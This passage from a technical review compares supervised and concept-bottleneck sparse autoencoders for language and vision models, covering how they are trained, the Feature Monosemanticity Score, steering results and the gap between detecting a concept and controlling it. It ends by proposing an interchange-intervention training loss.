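Srivastava, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse “Conditioned” Autoencoders*, extended the design to eight concepts (toxicity, Shakespearean style and six emotions), with one slot each, and called the result M-SCAR. For toxicity and style, a random positive example scored above a random negative one more than 90% of the time, which is about as good as SCAR models trained for a single concept. They could also strengthen the style and reduce toxicity at the same time. Prompts designed to elicit harmful content raised the model's toxicity score from 0.30 to 0.85, but only to 0.45 when they suppressed the toxicity slot. They left open how many concepts one SAE can hold and whether similar concepts interfere.

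The most thorough version is the Guided SAE, or G-SAE, which Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, presented at the NeurIPS conference. Its latents pass through a sigmoid, so a slot's value $z_i$ can be compared directly with its label $y_i$. For $m$ slots the conditioning loss is the average

$$\mathcal{L}_{c} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl[y_i\log z_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-z_i)\bigr].$$

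The main experiments again used Llama 3 8B. The datasets were RealToxicityPrompts, lines of Shakespeare paired with modern paraphrases, and text marked for 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers. The SAE had 24,576 latents and kept 2,048 of them active on each token. This is half the dimension of the activation, so the code is sparse only relative to the size of the dictionary.

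### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

A latent is monosemantic if it stands for only one concept. To measure this, Härle and colleagues defined the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which uses decision trees to predict a concept from the latents.

1. Train a tree. The latent at its root is the best single predictor, and its accuracy on a balanced test is $\text{acc}_0$.
2. Delete that latent, train again and record the new root accuracy $\text{acc}_1$. The local score is $2(\text{acc}_0 - \text{acc}_1)$. It reaches 1 if a perfect latent leaves only guesswork behind.
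3. Return to the full set of latents and let the tree use more and more of them until it is almost perfect. The global score is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy over $\text{acc}_0$. It is high if extra latents add little.
4. Multiply $\text{acc}_0$ by the mean of the local and global scores. For several concepts, average the results.

For user names, G-SAE's best latent was 93% accurate, with a local score of 0.53 and a global score of 0.94. Its FMS is $0.93 \times (0.53 + 0.94)/2 = 0.68$. The unconditioned SAE's FMS is $0.69 \times (0.04 + 0.71)/2 = 0.26$. On the string "20jey.malov", the unconditioned SAE's user name and email latents activated together or not at all, whereas G-SAE activated only the user name slot.

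Latents that contain no information about the concept still get an FMS of 0.25. Their accuracy is 0.5, their local score is 0, and their global score is 1 because adding more of them never improves accuracy. Two identical latents that both match the concept perfectly score only 0.5, because deleting one doesn't lower accuracy.

### G-SAE against an unconditioned SAE

Conditioning raised the average FMS from 0.27 to 0.52. For all 26 concepts, the latent at the root of the tree was the one assigned during training, so the binding worked. The third and fourth columns below give accuracies, with the fourth calculated from the published local scores.

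| Concept | SAE | Best latent | Best latent once the first is gone | FMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Unconditioned | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Toxicity | G-SAE | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | Unconditioned | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shakespearean style | G-SAE | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Privacy (24 concepts) | Unconditioned | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Privacy (24 concepts) | G-SAE | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

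On average, the unconditioned SAE needed about 41 latents to match the accuracy of one G-SAE slot. For user names, IP addresses and phone numbers, it needed more than 750.

The fourth column is less encouraging. Without its slot, G-SAE still has a latent that predicts toxicity at 71%, slightly better than the best latent of the SAE trained without labels. The same is true of style. Conditioning has added a good detector without removing the concept from the free latents, which the loss does not require. Among these free latents, Härle and colleagues show that the second-best toxicity latent responds to swear words and the third-best style latent to words such as "shall". These latents may be legitimate features, but an intervention on the slot would not change them.

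The unconditioned SAE in the table, trained only on the small labelled datasets, seems to have been a weak baseline for toxicity. A publicly available SAE for the same model, trained on 8.5 billion tokens of general text, scored 0.42 for toxicity without conditioning, above G-SAE's 0.37, though it scored far lower than G-SAE on style (0.37) and privacy (0.24). The comparison is loose because the two dictionaries differ in size and training data.

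Fine-tuning that public SAE with the conditioning loss took only a few million tokens and raised its scores to 0.49 for toxicity, 0.46 for style and 0.33 for privacy. This method can therefore add slots to an existing dictionary with little training. It did little harm for toxicity and style, but for privacy, the score for how well the language model still predicts text from the SAE's reconstructions fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

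When both were trained from scratch, G-SAE performed about as well as the unconditioned SAE on most of a standard benchmark, but its reconstruction error on the privacy data was twice as high (0.26 versus 0.13).

### Labels, examples and weights

Labels for whole texts are easy to collect, and for toxicity and style G-SAE copies them to every token. Many of these token labels are wrong, since a word like "the" isn't toxic even in an insult. Härle and colleagues argue that such tokens average out. In a balanced dataset, if an activation is equally common in toxic and harmless texts, its expected loss is lowest when the pre-activation is 0. The sigmoid then gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 for either label, so training moves the slot's sigmoid output toward 0.5 for neutral words rather than toward 0.

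The privacy data, which has labels for individual words, produced the highest FMS. Härle and colleagues attribute the low toxicity score to toxicity being a more complex concept. Copied labels may also contribute, but they can't fully explain the low score, because style also had copied labels and reached 0.57. Style is usually present throughout most of a sentence, whereas toxicity can be confined to a word or two.

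Finding a direction in frozen activations can take a modest number of labelled examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, gave each method 144 labelled texts per concept, half of them positive. A language model wrote the examples for under a cent per concept. Training an entire dictionary alongside the slot may take more examples, although some training schemes label only a small fraction of samples.

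*AxBench* also tests detectors on hard negatives, which are texts that use a related word in a different sense. These are worth including in a slot's training data too, because a slot trained without them can learn the word instead of the concept. Rare concepts need oversampling, because if only 5% of tokens have the label, a slot that is almost always off is still right about 95% of the time.

G-SAE weights the reconstruction and conditioning terms equally by default. This works because G-SAE divides the squared reconstruction error by the squared size of the activation, which brings the two terms to a similar scale. In early trials, higher weights on the conditioning term made the slots more interpretable and the reconstruction slightly worse.

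Random labelling errors do limited damage. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the best value for a clearly toxic activation is 0.9 instead of 1, still above any sensible threshold. Systematic errors are more serious because the slot learns them. The scores in RealToxicityPrompts come from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, and the same classifier scores G-SAE's detoxification results. A slot that had learned the classifier's systematic errors would therefore score well on that test.

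Correlated concepts are a harder problem. G-SAE's slot for first names responds weakly to last names, and vice versa. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of correlation by generating about 380,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They then made chosen pairs, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often. Classifiers trained on the labels performed consistently up to a correlation of about 0.5 and worse beyond it, but they still did better than SAEs up to 0.9. As with the supervised dictionary, the remedy is to add examples in which the concepts occur separately.

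Another option is to penalize correlation between slots. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) does this between groups of concepts, such as objects and styles, in an SAE for an image generator. The penalty would be a mistake where the concepts do occur together. *SAEmnesia* also chooses its slots differently, first training an SAE without labels, then assigning each concept to the latent that responds to it most selectively, and only then adding supervision. Its classification loss covers only examples where the concept is present, so it relies on the sparsity penalty to keep the latent off elsewhere.

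### Why a perfect detector may control nothing

The conditioning loss contains the slot's encoder row $U_0$ and its bias, but not its decoder direction $D_0$. It trains what switches the slot on and has no direct influence on what the slot writes. Only the reconstruction error trains $D_0$. Let $r$ be the part of the activation that the other latents leave unexplained. With everything else fixed, the best decoder direction is

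$$D_0 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_0\, r]}{\mathbb{E}[z_0^2]}.$$

For example, let the activation be $h = (t, s)$, where $t$ is 1 for toxic text and 0 otherwise, and suppose the model reads toxicity from $t$. One free latent already writes $t$ along the direction $(1, 0)$, and another writes $s$. The slot matches the label perfectly, but the free latents already reconstruct all of $h$, so $r = 0$ and $D_0 = (0, 0)$. Reconstruction is exact and the conditioning loss is at its minimum, yet swapping the slot's value between a toxic and a harmless text changes nothing.

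A sparsity penalty discourages such duplication, since two latents are active where one would do, but an SAE with 2,048 active latents still has plenty of room for it. G-SAE's other latents retain some toxicity information, so duplication could occur there.

Even a slot that writes a substantial vector may have little effect, because the reconstruction error rewards directions that occur together with the label, whether or not the model uses them. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found an example when they asked Gemma-2-2B about places and things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier could separate fake entities from real ones perfectly, but the model still invented answers to most of the fake questions. One latent in a public SAE was active on 88% of the fake entities and none of the real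 ones, but amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 didn't change the number of refusals. The difference between the average fake and real activations also separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often.

One direction can both detect a behaviour and control it. The same model normally wraps its JSON output in code-formatting marks, and Galeone and colleagues found a direction that revealed this choice and, when added, removed the marks on every query. Contrary to their hopes, the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one did not predict which behaviours can be steered. Even for JSON, a detector built separately from average activations was nearly perpendicular to the direction that removed the marks. The reliable test was to intervene and look at the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes the same failure for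 other concepts, which are present in the activation but not aligned with the model's output, so steering has no effect.

The pattern is common among ordinary SAE latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each latent two scores. Both use a list of the words that the latent's decoder direction most promotes in the output. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating words that are on the list, and the output score measures how much amplifying the latent makes words on the list more likely. Among 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma models, few scored high on both. One latent that responded to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score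 of 0.81, and steered the text coherently.

Detectors were concentrated in the first half of the network, and latents with a direct effect on the output were concentrated in the last third. SCAR's slot at layer 25 of 32 is in the later region, while G-SAE's slots at layers 3 and 11 are in the earlier one. G-SAE's slots may still affect the output, since Llama may differ from Gemma and the output score overlooks latents that work through several later layers. But in an ordinary SAE, a user can discard latents with low output scores, which improved steering two- to threefold in tests by Arad and colleagues. A dictionary with one reserved slot per concept offers no obvious replacement if that slot only detects the concept without affecting the output.

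### What the steering experiments test

G-SAE does steer text, which seems at first to answer the objection. The success rate below averages a measure of the concept with a language model's rating of the text's quality. The difference vector is a supervised steering direction that needs no SAE.

| Method | Less toxicity | More Shakespearean style | Both | Fewer privacy violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
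| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Difference vector | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Unconditioned SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The gains are clearest for style and privacy. For toxicity there was little left to gain, because the unsteered model already scored 0.89.

What these experiments steer with, however, is a rescaled copy of the slot's decoder direction. For a single concept, Härle and colleagues add

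$$\alpha\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert_2}{\lVert D_0\rVert_2}\,D_0$$

to the activation, so the added vector always has length $|\alpha|$ times that of the activation. A decoder direction of length 0.001 steers exactly as hard as one of length 1. For toxicity $\alpha$ was −0.4, which adds a vector 40% as long as the activation. For privacy it was −3, well outside the range from −1 to 1 that they recommend. The results are good evidence that conditioning gives $D_0$ a useful direction. They don't show that the slot has any noticeable effect at the strength it has in the dictionary.

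*SAEmnesia* comes closer to testing the slot itself. To erase an object from generated images, Cassano and colleagues multiply the value of the single latent assigned to it by a negative number and decode as usual, without rescaling the decoder direction to the activation's norm. On an object-removal benchmark, this did 9.22% better than the leading method based on an unsupervised SAE. Choosing an existing latent may have helped, because its decoder direction already contributed to the reconstruction before supervision began. The multiplier still has to be tuned, and it gives the latent a negative value, which never occurs without intervention.

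Success on the target concept also doesn't show that an edit is selective. Mueller and colleagues found that most SAE latents predicted only one concept, but on average steering the best latent for a concept changed that concept less than it changed all the others combined. Those SAEs had no slots, so the figures don't apply directly to G-SAE. The G-SAE experiments don't include an interchange intervention on the slot, which would test both its strength and its selectivity. This test would copy the slot's value from a toxic text into a harmless one, leave $D_0$ at its trained length, and check the other concepts as well.

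## Adding a concept bottleneck to a sparse autoencoder

A reserved latent trained with G-SAE's conditioning loss can match its label perfectly and still add nothing to the reconstruction. A concept bottleneck is meant to prevent this by making the reconstruction or a prediction depend partly on the named concepts. Researchers have tried to limit how much information bypasses the concepts by deleting many of the free latents, training the concepts first, predicting a class from the reserved latents alone, or leaving out free latents entirely.

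### Scoring and pruning an existing SAE

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, CVPR 2026) describes the CB-SAE, a dictionary for vision encoders, the networks that turn an image into activations. The encoder feeds either LLaVA, which answers questions about images, or UnCLIP, which generates a new image from an existing one. The method starts by deleting latents from an ordinary SAE, which in the main experiments has 65,536 latents and is applied to layer 22 of CLIP's image encoder.

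Each latent gets one score for interpretability and one for steerability. For interpretability, the CLIP-Dissect tool records the latent's value on many images and compares these values with CLIP's ratings of how well each image matches each concept name on a list. The latent takes the best-matching name, and the strength of the match is its score. For steerability, the experimenters set the latent to a high fixed value, show LLaVA a blank white image and ask it to name what is shown in one word. The score is how close the answer is in meaning to the latent's name. Amplifying the "dishwasher" latent produces "Dishwasher", but amplifying a "file cabinet" latent produces "Fax".

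Only 18.8% of the latents scored above average on both measures, and 36.3% scored below average on both. The average is an arbitrary cutoff. When Kulkarni and colleagues instead counted a latent as steerable if it scored above the typical neuron of the original encoder, the share that met both cutoffs rose to 29.1%.

The SAE also lacked many concepts a user might want. It had a matching latent for 96.3% of 1,197 basic visual properties and objects, 72.8% of 4,729 concepts written for ImageNet, the photo collection it was trained on, and 28.0% of 20,000 common English words. These figures probably exaggerate the gaps, because each latent gets only one name even when several near-synonyms on a long list fit it. Many English words also don't name anything visible.

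Pruning adds the two scores, ranks the latents by the sum and keeps the top 30,000. It deletes the other latents' encoder rows and decoder columns, which makes the reconstruction worse. On average, zeroing a latent with two low scores raised the reconstruction error about four times as much as zeroing one with two high scores.

### Training slots for the missing concepts

The user then supplies a list of wanted concepts. The method crosses off those that the SAE already covers and gives each of the others a slot, about 2,200 in all. These slots form a small concept autoencoder alongside the pruned SAE:

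$$q = E(h-b), \qquad \hat h = D'z' + D_q\,\mathrm{TopK}(q) + b .$$

Here $z'$ and $D'$ are the retained latents and their decoder directions, which stay frozen, and $b$ is the SAE's bias. The concept encoder $E$ computes the scores $q$, TopK keeps the five largest, and the concept decoder $D_q$ decodes them into the reconstruction.

Training needs a label for every image-concept pair. A smaller CLIP model rates how well each image matches each concept name, and these ratings $y$ serve as pseudo-labels. Training alternates between three losses, each with its own optimizer, so there are no loss weights to choose.

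1. The reconstruction loss $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2$ updates both $E$ and $D_q$, so the slots learn to replace some of what pruning removed.
2. The interpretability loss updates only $E$. For each concept $k$, it takes the slot's scores across a batch of images, $q_k$, and the matching pseudo-labels, $y_k$, normalizes both, cubes every entry and maximizes the cosine similarity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = -\sum_k \frac{q_k^3\cdot y_k^3}{\lVert q_k^3\rVert_2\,\lVert y_k^3\rVert_2}.$$

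3. The cyclic loss updates only $D_q$. It passes the reconstruction back through the concept encoder to get $\hat q = E(\hat h - b)$, then applies the same comparison to $\hat q$ and $y$.

Cubing turns a twofold difference between two images into an eightfold one, so the images that show a concept most clearly dominate the comparison. The cyclic loss gives the decoder a supervised signal, which G-SAE's conditioning loss did not. If the decoder represents "mansion" with a direction that the encoder does not detect as "mansion", the loss rises and training changes the direction. Holding the encoder fixed at this step keeps it from adapting to the decoder's errors.

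However, the cyclic loss does not force a slot to contribute anything, because it re-encodes the whole reconstruction, including the part from the retained latents. In the earlier toy example, $\hat h = h$, so re-encoding gives the right toxicity score even though the toxicity slot contributed nothing. In the CB-SAE, the slots have something to reconstruct because of pruning. The cyclic loss also tests whether the concept encoder can recover the concept scores from the decoder's output, but that doesn't guarantee that LLaVA will respond to that output. In the ablation, adding this loss raised steerability by 2.9% and left interpretability about the same.

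Pseudo-labels make it easy to try any list of words, but the slots inherit the annotating model's errors. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) warns that automatically chosen concepts can include things no image shows, such as "spicy" or "loud". It also finds leakage in a method that labels images with an object detector, because the annotation depends on the image's class. For example, if the detector looks for whiskers only in pictures of cats, the whiskers label also reveals that the picture shows a cat. CLIP avoids this leakage because it rates every image against every concept.

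### Where the CB-SAE's gains come from

The CB-SAE improved interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%, averaged over all models and metrics. The table shows the mean score per latent before and after adding the concept bottleneck. The first steerability test sets all other latents to zero, and the second leaves them at their values for a white image. UnCLIP's steerability is scored by comparing images instead of words, so its scores are not comparable with LLaVA's.

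| Steered model | Interpretability | Steerability, others at zero | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.154 → 0.244 | 0.198 → 0.261 | 0.203 → 0.250 |
| LLaVA-MORE | 0.194 → 0.291 | 0.179 → 0.192 | 0.177 → 0.189 |
| UnCLIP | 0.058 → 0.092 | 0.642 → 0.659 | 0.654 → 0.664 |

Splitting the LLaVA-1.5 result by type of latent gives a different impression of what the bottleneck adds.

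| Latents | Approximate number | Interpretability | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 65,500 | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Discarded | 35,500 | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Retained | 30,000 | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| Concept slots | 2,200 | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Whole CB-SAE | 32,200 | 0.244 | 0.250 |

Pruning alone accounts for the entire gain in steerability and nearly all of the gain in interpretability. Some of the steerability gain was guaranteed, because the method keeps the latents that do well on a steering test and then reports their average on much the same test. The concept slots slightly lower the average steerability because they steer less well than the retained latents, even though they are the best detectors in the dictionary. The same gap between detection and control appeared in language models.

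The comparison is somewhat unfair to the slots, since they received only the concepts that the SAE had failed to learn, which are probably harder. But when Kulkarni and colleagues dropped the SAE and gave every wanted concept a slot, the interpretability and steerability scores were 0.308 and 0.232, both still below those of the retained latents.

For steering, then, choosing good latents may matter more than training new ones. *AnyBottle* (2026) builds a bottleneck by picking latents one at a time from an unsupervised dictionary, keeping only those it needs to reproduce a teacher model's behaviour. If so, the reason to add slots is to cover concepts that the dictionary lacks.

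In another ablation in the CB-SAE supplement, pruning by steerability alone raised the white-image score further, to 0.269, but made reconstruction worse. CLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photos from reconstructed activations fell from 74.1% to 71.0%, but only to 73.8% when pruning used both scores. How well a concept's slot steers one model also evidently does little to predict how well it steers another. Across 1,329 concepts that had slots in both the LLaVA and UnCLIP dictionaries, the correlation between the two steerability scores was only 0.06, though the two setups used different CLIP encoders and layers.

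### Concept-SAE: presence scores, masks and staged training

A single number holds little information about a visual concept such as a beard, and much of the rest may end up in the free latents. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each slot a presence score between 0 and 1 and a mask marking where the concept is in the image. Two existing models supply the labels. A vision-language model classifies the concept as present or absent, and a segmentation model outlines it. If the concept is classified as absent, the mask is set to zero everywhere.

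Ding and colleagues train the parts in three stages.

1. The concept encoder learns to predict the scores and masks from the activation $h$, using squared error and a penalty that keeps each concept's evidence in few channels or image patches.
2. With the encoder frozen, a concept decoder learns to reconstruct $h$ from each mask multiplied by its score. This gives $\hat h_{\text{concept}}$.
3. An additional 36 free units, which Ding and colleagues call free tokens, learn to reconstruct what is left. With $z_{\text{free}}$ for their values and $\hat h_{\text{free}}$ for what they write, the loss is

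$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{free}} = \lVert \hat h_{\text{free}} + \hat h_{\text{concept}} - h\rVert_2^2 + \lVert z_{\text{free}}\rVert_1 .$$

The order gives the concepts the first chance to explain the activation. In the toy example, where $h = (t, s)$ and the slot equals the toxicity value $t$, training the slot's decoder before any free latents exist gives

$$D_0 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[t\,h]}{\mathbb{E}[t^2]} = \bigl(1,\; \mathbb{E}[s \mid t=1]\bigr).$$

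With staged training, the slot writes toxicity at full strength instead of writing nothing. But it also writes the average of $s$ on toxic texts, so its output includes part of any property that tends to accompany its concept.

Masks should reduce this risk by tying each concept to a region. Ding and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by training slots only for facial concepts. They divided the reconstruction error on the background by the error on the face, so a ratio above 1 means the concepts reconstruct the face better. In three early layers of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, Concept-SAE's ratios were between 1.40 and 1.47, while a baseline that learned concept embeddings from presence labels alone had ratios between 0.98 and 1.02.

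The evidence that concept information doesn't leak into the free units is weaker. Duplicating what the concepts already reconstruct doesn't improve the reconstruction, but the free units can still encode any information about a concept that its slot missed. Ding and colleagues describe the two parts as orthogonal, although no term in the loss enforces this. Their evidence that the free units still discover features is a few meaningful examples they found by manual search.

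### Detection, editing and stability tests

Ding and colleagues' detection test uses only the presence scores. They altered images with small pixel changes computed to fool the classifier, expecting the scores to become less certain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when scores are near 0.5. In layer 4 of a vision transformer on CelebA, average entropy was 0.223 for ordinary images, 0.246 for misclassified ones and 0.379 for altered ones. Flagging images with entropy above a threshold worked better than six existing detectors on both models and both datasets. On CelebA with the transformer, an altered image had higher entropy than an unaltered one 97.4% of the time, while the best existing detector ranked such pairs correctly 90.1% of the time.

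The pattern does not always hold. On ImageNet, entropy in the transformer's first layers was lower for altered images than for ordinary ones. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, detection reached 86.9% even though average entropy at the layer used was almost the same for ordinary and altered images (0.185 and 0.186). Even good detection shows only that the encoder responds to the alteration.

The editing test, which does use the decoder, started with CelebA images in which a classifier had labelled men as women or women as men. The experimenters set the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 for the misclassified men and to 0 for the misclassified women. They decoded the result, replaced the original activation with it and ran the rest of the classifier. Many predictions changed to the correct label, especially after edits to the deeper layers of the transformer.

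These edits keep the scores within their trained range of 0 to 1, so they are better evidence about the dictionary than steering with a value of 50. But the experimenters knew the right answer and pushed towards it, using concepts closely tied to gender. They did not check whether the edit changed anything else, and they replaced the whole activation, including the reconstruction error.

For the stability test, Ding and colleagues measured how far the pixel changes shifted the concept scores at each layer. They predicted that retraining the most affected layer would make the classifier most robust, then retrained one layer at a time on a mix of ordinary and altered images. On CelebA, retraining the three transformer layers with the largest shifts gave the largest gains. Retraining layer 4 raised accuracy on altered images from 70.1% to 87.0%, while retraining layer 11, which had the smallest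 shift, raised it only to 74.3%. In ResNet-18, both the shift and the gain mostly grew with depth, so depth could explain the link between them.

### ClassifSAE: concepts that must predict the model's answer

A bottleneck can also require the reserved latents to predict an answer. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, do this with ClassifSAE, which studies language models that sort texts into categories such as "sports" or "business". It reads one activation per text, usually from the token just before the answer. A simple linear classifier $g$ must reproduce the model's predicted category $\hat y$ from a small reserved set of latents, $z_{\text{class}}$:

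$$\mathcal{L} = 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \mathrm{CE}\bigl(g(z_{\text{class}}),\, \hat y\bigr) + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}},$$

where CE is the cross-entropy. The last term discourages latents that are active on too many texts. In a batch of 500, each latent may be active on 50 texts for free, and any activity beyond its 50 strongest texts adds to the loss.

The only training label is the category that the model itself predicted. After training, another language model names the latents from the texts that activate them. In a model trained on news, the names included "Tech-Corporations" and "Cybersecurity-Spam". One latent helped explain why the model misclassified a report on Olympic basketball as "World". The report activated two sports latents, but the news agency's initials, "AFP", strongly activated a latent linked to world news.

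For the evaluation, Le Bail and colleagues kept 20 latents and set the rest to zero. Across seven language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the activation with this reduced reconstruction preserved 96% to 98% of the models' predictions on average. The tasks had only two to four categories, which made predictions easier to preserve.

The harder test is to remove one concept at a time and count how often the prediction changes on texts where that concept was active. Removing a ClassifSAE concept changed the prediction 10% to 18% of the time, more often than removing one from an ordinary top-k SAE on six of the seven models. Texts that activated the same ClassifSAE concept were also more alike. In the ablations, the stronger effects on predictions came mainly from the classifier, and the greater similarity came mainly from the activity penalty.

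ClassifSAE's cross-entropy does not contain the decoder, so, like G-SAE's conditioning loss, it does not directly train the decoder. HI-Concept instead runs the rest of the language model during training and rewards concepts whose removal changes the model's output. Its concepts changed more predictions than ClassifSAE's on six of the seven models, but they were active on 39% to 62% of texts and had less consistent meanings. Training was also slower, taking 84 minutes on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 14 for ClassifSAE.

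### The decoder-only supervised SAE

At the fully supervised end of the range, every latent is assigned to a concept. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* gives each concept a block of ten numbers. The block holds the same learned values for every prompt that mentions the concept, and zeros for all other prompts. Training adjusts these values and a decoder to reconstruct the embeddings of about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. The method has no encoder, and it needs no sparsity penalty because the sparsity is fixed in advance. Training took 12 minutes on one GPU.

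Because a concept's block never varies, its contribution to the reconstruction is a fixed vector. Write $D_k$ for the decoder columns of concept $k$, $y_k$ for its block and $\sigma$ for the activation function. For a prompt with the set $S$ of concepts,

$$\hat h = \sum_{k\in S} D_k\,\sigma(y_k) = \sum_{k \in S} u_k .$$

This is the supervised feature dictionary from the indirect object task without its mean term, so least squares could fit it directly. The paper proposes larger blocks to separate concepts more finely. But one number per block can already produce any vector $u_k$, so larger blocks may affect training without changing what the dictionary can represent.

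The main experiment tested whether concepts could combine in new ways. The researchers left certain combinations of hair colour, eye colour and setting out of the training prompts, then created those combinations by swapping brown hair for blond. The hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, though other parts of the image sometimes changed too. The method has no encoder, so it cannot read concepts from a new activation, and the paper acknowledges that the method cannot discover unlabelled features. The paper suggests adding an encoder but does not train one.

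### Comparing the four designs

| Method | Source of labels | Free capacity | What must pass through the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SAE | CLIP's ratings of concept names | About 93% of latents | Part of what pruning removed from the reconstruction |
| Concept-SAE | A vision-language model and a segmentation model | 36 free units | Whatever the scores and masks can reconstruct |
| ClassifSAE | The studied model's own predictions | Most latents in training, none in evaluation | The predicted category |
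| Decoder-only supervised SAE | Concepts written into the prompts | None | The whole reconstruction |

The CB-SAE keeps the largest share of free latents, but it may still fail to discover new concepts, because pruning can delete the latents that represent them. Its interpretability score measures how well a latent matches a list of known concepts, so a latent for an unlisted concept will tend to score low. Pruning by steerability alone would not solve this, because that test also compares LLaVA's answer with a name from the list. A safer rule for a hybrid would delete only latents that duplicate a labelled concept or have no effect at all on the model's output.

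### Moving from images to language

Most of this evidence comes from images. LLaVA produces text, but the CB-SAE reads and edits LLaVA's image encoder. The decoder-only method uses text embeddings, but it is tested only on the resulting images. Only ClassifSAE works on the internal activations of language models, and it uses one activation per text on tasks with a few fixed answers.

Pseudo-labels are the easiest part to transfer. A language model can label the concepts in a passage, as CLIP does for images. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes a system that does this for over a trillion tokens, using more than 33,000 concepts. However, the system labels chunks of text, so a dictionary trained on single tokens would again need each chunk's labels copied to its tokens.

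In text, the counterpart of an image mask is a record of which words express a concept. This works for names and phone numbers, but sarcasm or formality may have no exact location. Ding and colleagues describe the same limitation for textures and other concepts spread across an image. The output score that Arad and colleagues used for language models could replace the white-image test for the steering score.

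The bottleneck can also be part of the language model itself, as in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained by Madsen and colleagues. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* announcement, the model divides its internal state into about 33,000 labelled concepts, about 100,000 concepts that it learns without labels, and a residual for everything else. The concepts feed the output through a linear path, so each concept's contribution to a prediction can be computed exactly. Madsen and colleagues report average benchmark scores within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. In their scaling experiments, the concepts accounted for more of each prediction, and the residual for less, in models trained with more compute. This approach requires training a new model from scratch, so it cannot localize the variables in an existing model.

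## Training on the model's output under intervention

A concept slot localizes a variable in an existing model only if changing the slot's value changes the model's output in the right way. The label losses used to train G-SAE and the CB-SAE cannot enforce this, because neither method runs the rest of the model during training. DAS runs it and trains entirely on the output after a swap, but it produces a single subspace instead of a dictionary. A natural hybrid is to apply the DAS loss to an SAE's slots while still training the free latents on reconstruction and sparsity.

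Researchers have used interchange interventions to train subspaces, non-linear maps and selections of existing latents, but nobody appears to have published work that uses them to train a language model SAE with free latents on labelled pairs. The objective below is therefore an untested proposal, although published experiments bear on several of its parts.

### The interchange loss for an SAE

Let $F_X$ be the slots reserved for a variable $X$. For a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, the swap and the loss are

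$$h' = h_b + \sum_{j\in F_X}\bigl(z_j^s - z_j^b\bigr)D_j,$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 + \mu\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(\mathcal{N}_{h'}(b),\; \mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_{h'}(b)$ is the model's output on the base when $h'$ replaces its activation, $\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the causal model's output after the same swap, and CE is the cross-entropy between them.

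1. Run the model on the source up to the SAE's layer and encode the activation.
2. Do the same for the base.
3. Overwrite the base's values for the slots in $F_X$ with the source's values.
4. Decode only the change and add it to the base activation.
5. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the causal model's answer.
6. Send the gradient back through the frozen layers to the SAE, and update its encoder and decoder together with the other two terms.

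Step 4 keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the edit, as Cunningham and colleagues do. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of robot-control models, uses the same kind of edit to rescale chosen latents.

Unlike G-SAE's conditioning loss, this loss trains the decoder. If $g$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to $h'$, the gradient for a slot's decoder direction is $(z_j^s - z_j^b)\,g$. The toxicity slot described earlier matched its label perfectly but had a decoder direction of zero. Swapping its value between a toxic and a harmless text changed nothing, so the interchange loss would be high and would push the decoder towards a direction that the model uses.

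The interchange loss cannot train a slot that is off on both inputs, because the difference is zero and neither the slot's encoder nor its decoder receives a gradient. A label loss can first train when the slot is active, and the interchange loss can then train what it writes.

### Training pairs and compute

The recipe that Geiger and colleagues used for DAS also applies here. A causal model generates the training examples, each consisting of a base input, a source input, the variable to swap and the answer that should result. The SAE also needs a large sample of ordinary activations for the reconstruction and sparsity terms, because free latents trained only on task prompts are unlikely to learn anything beyond the task.

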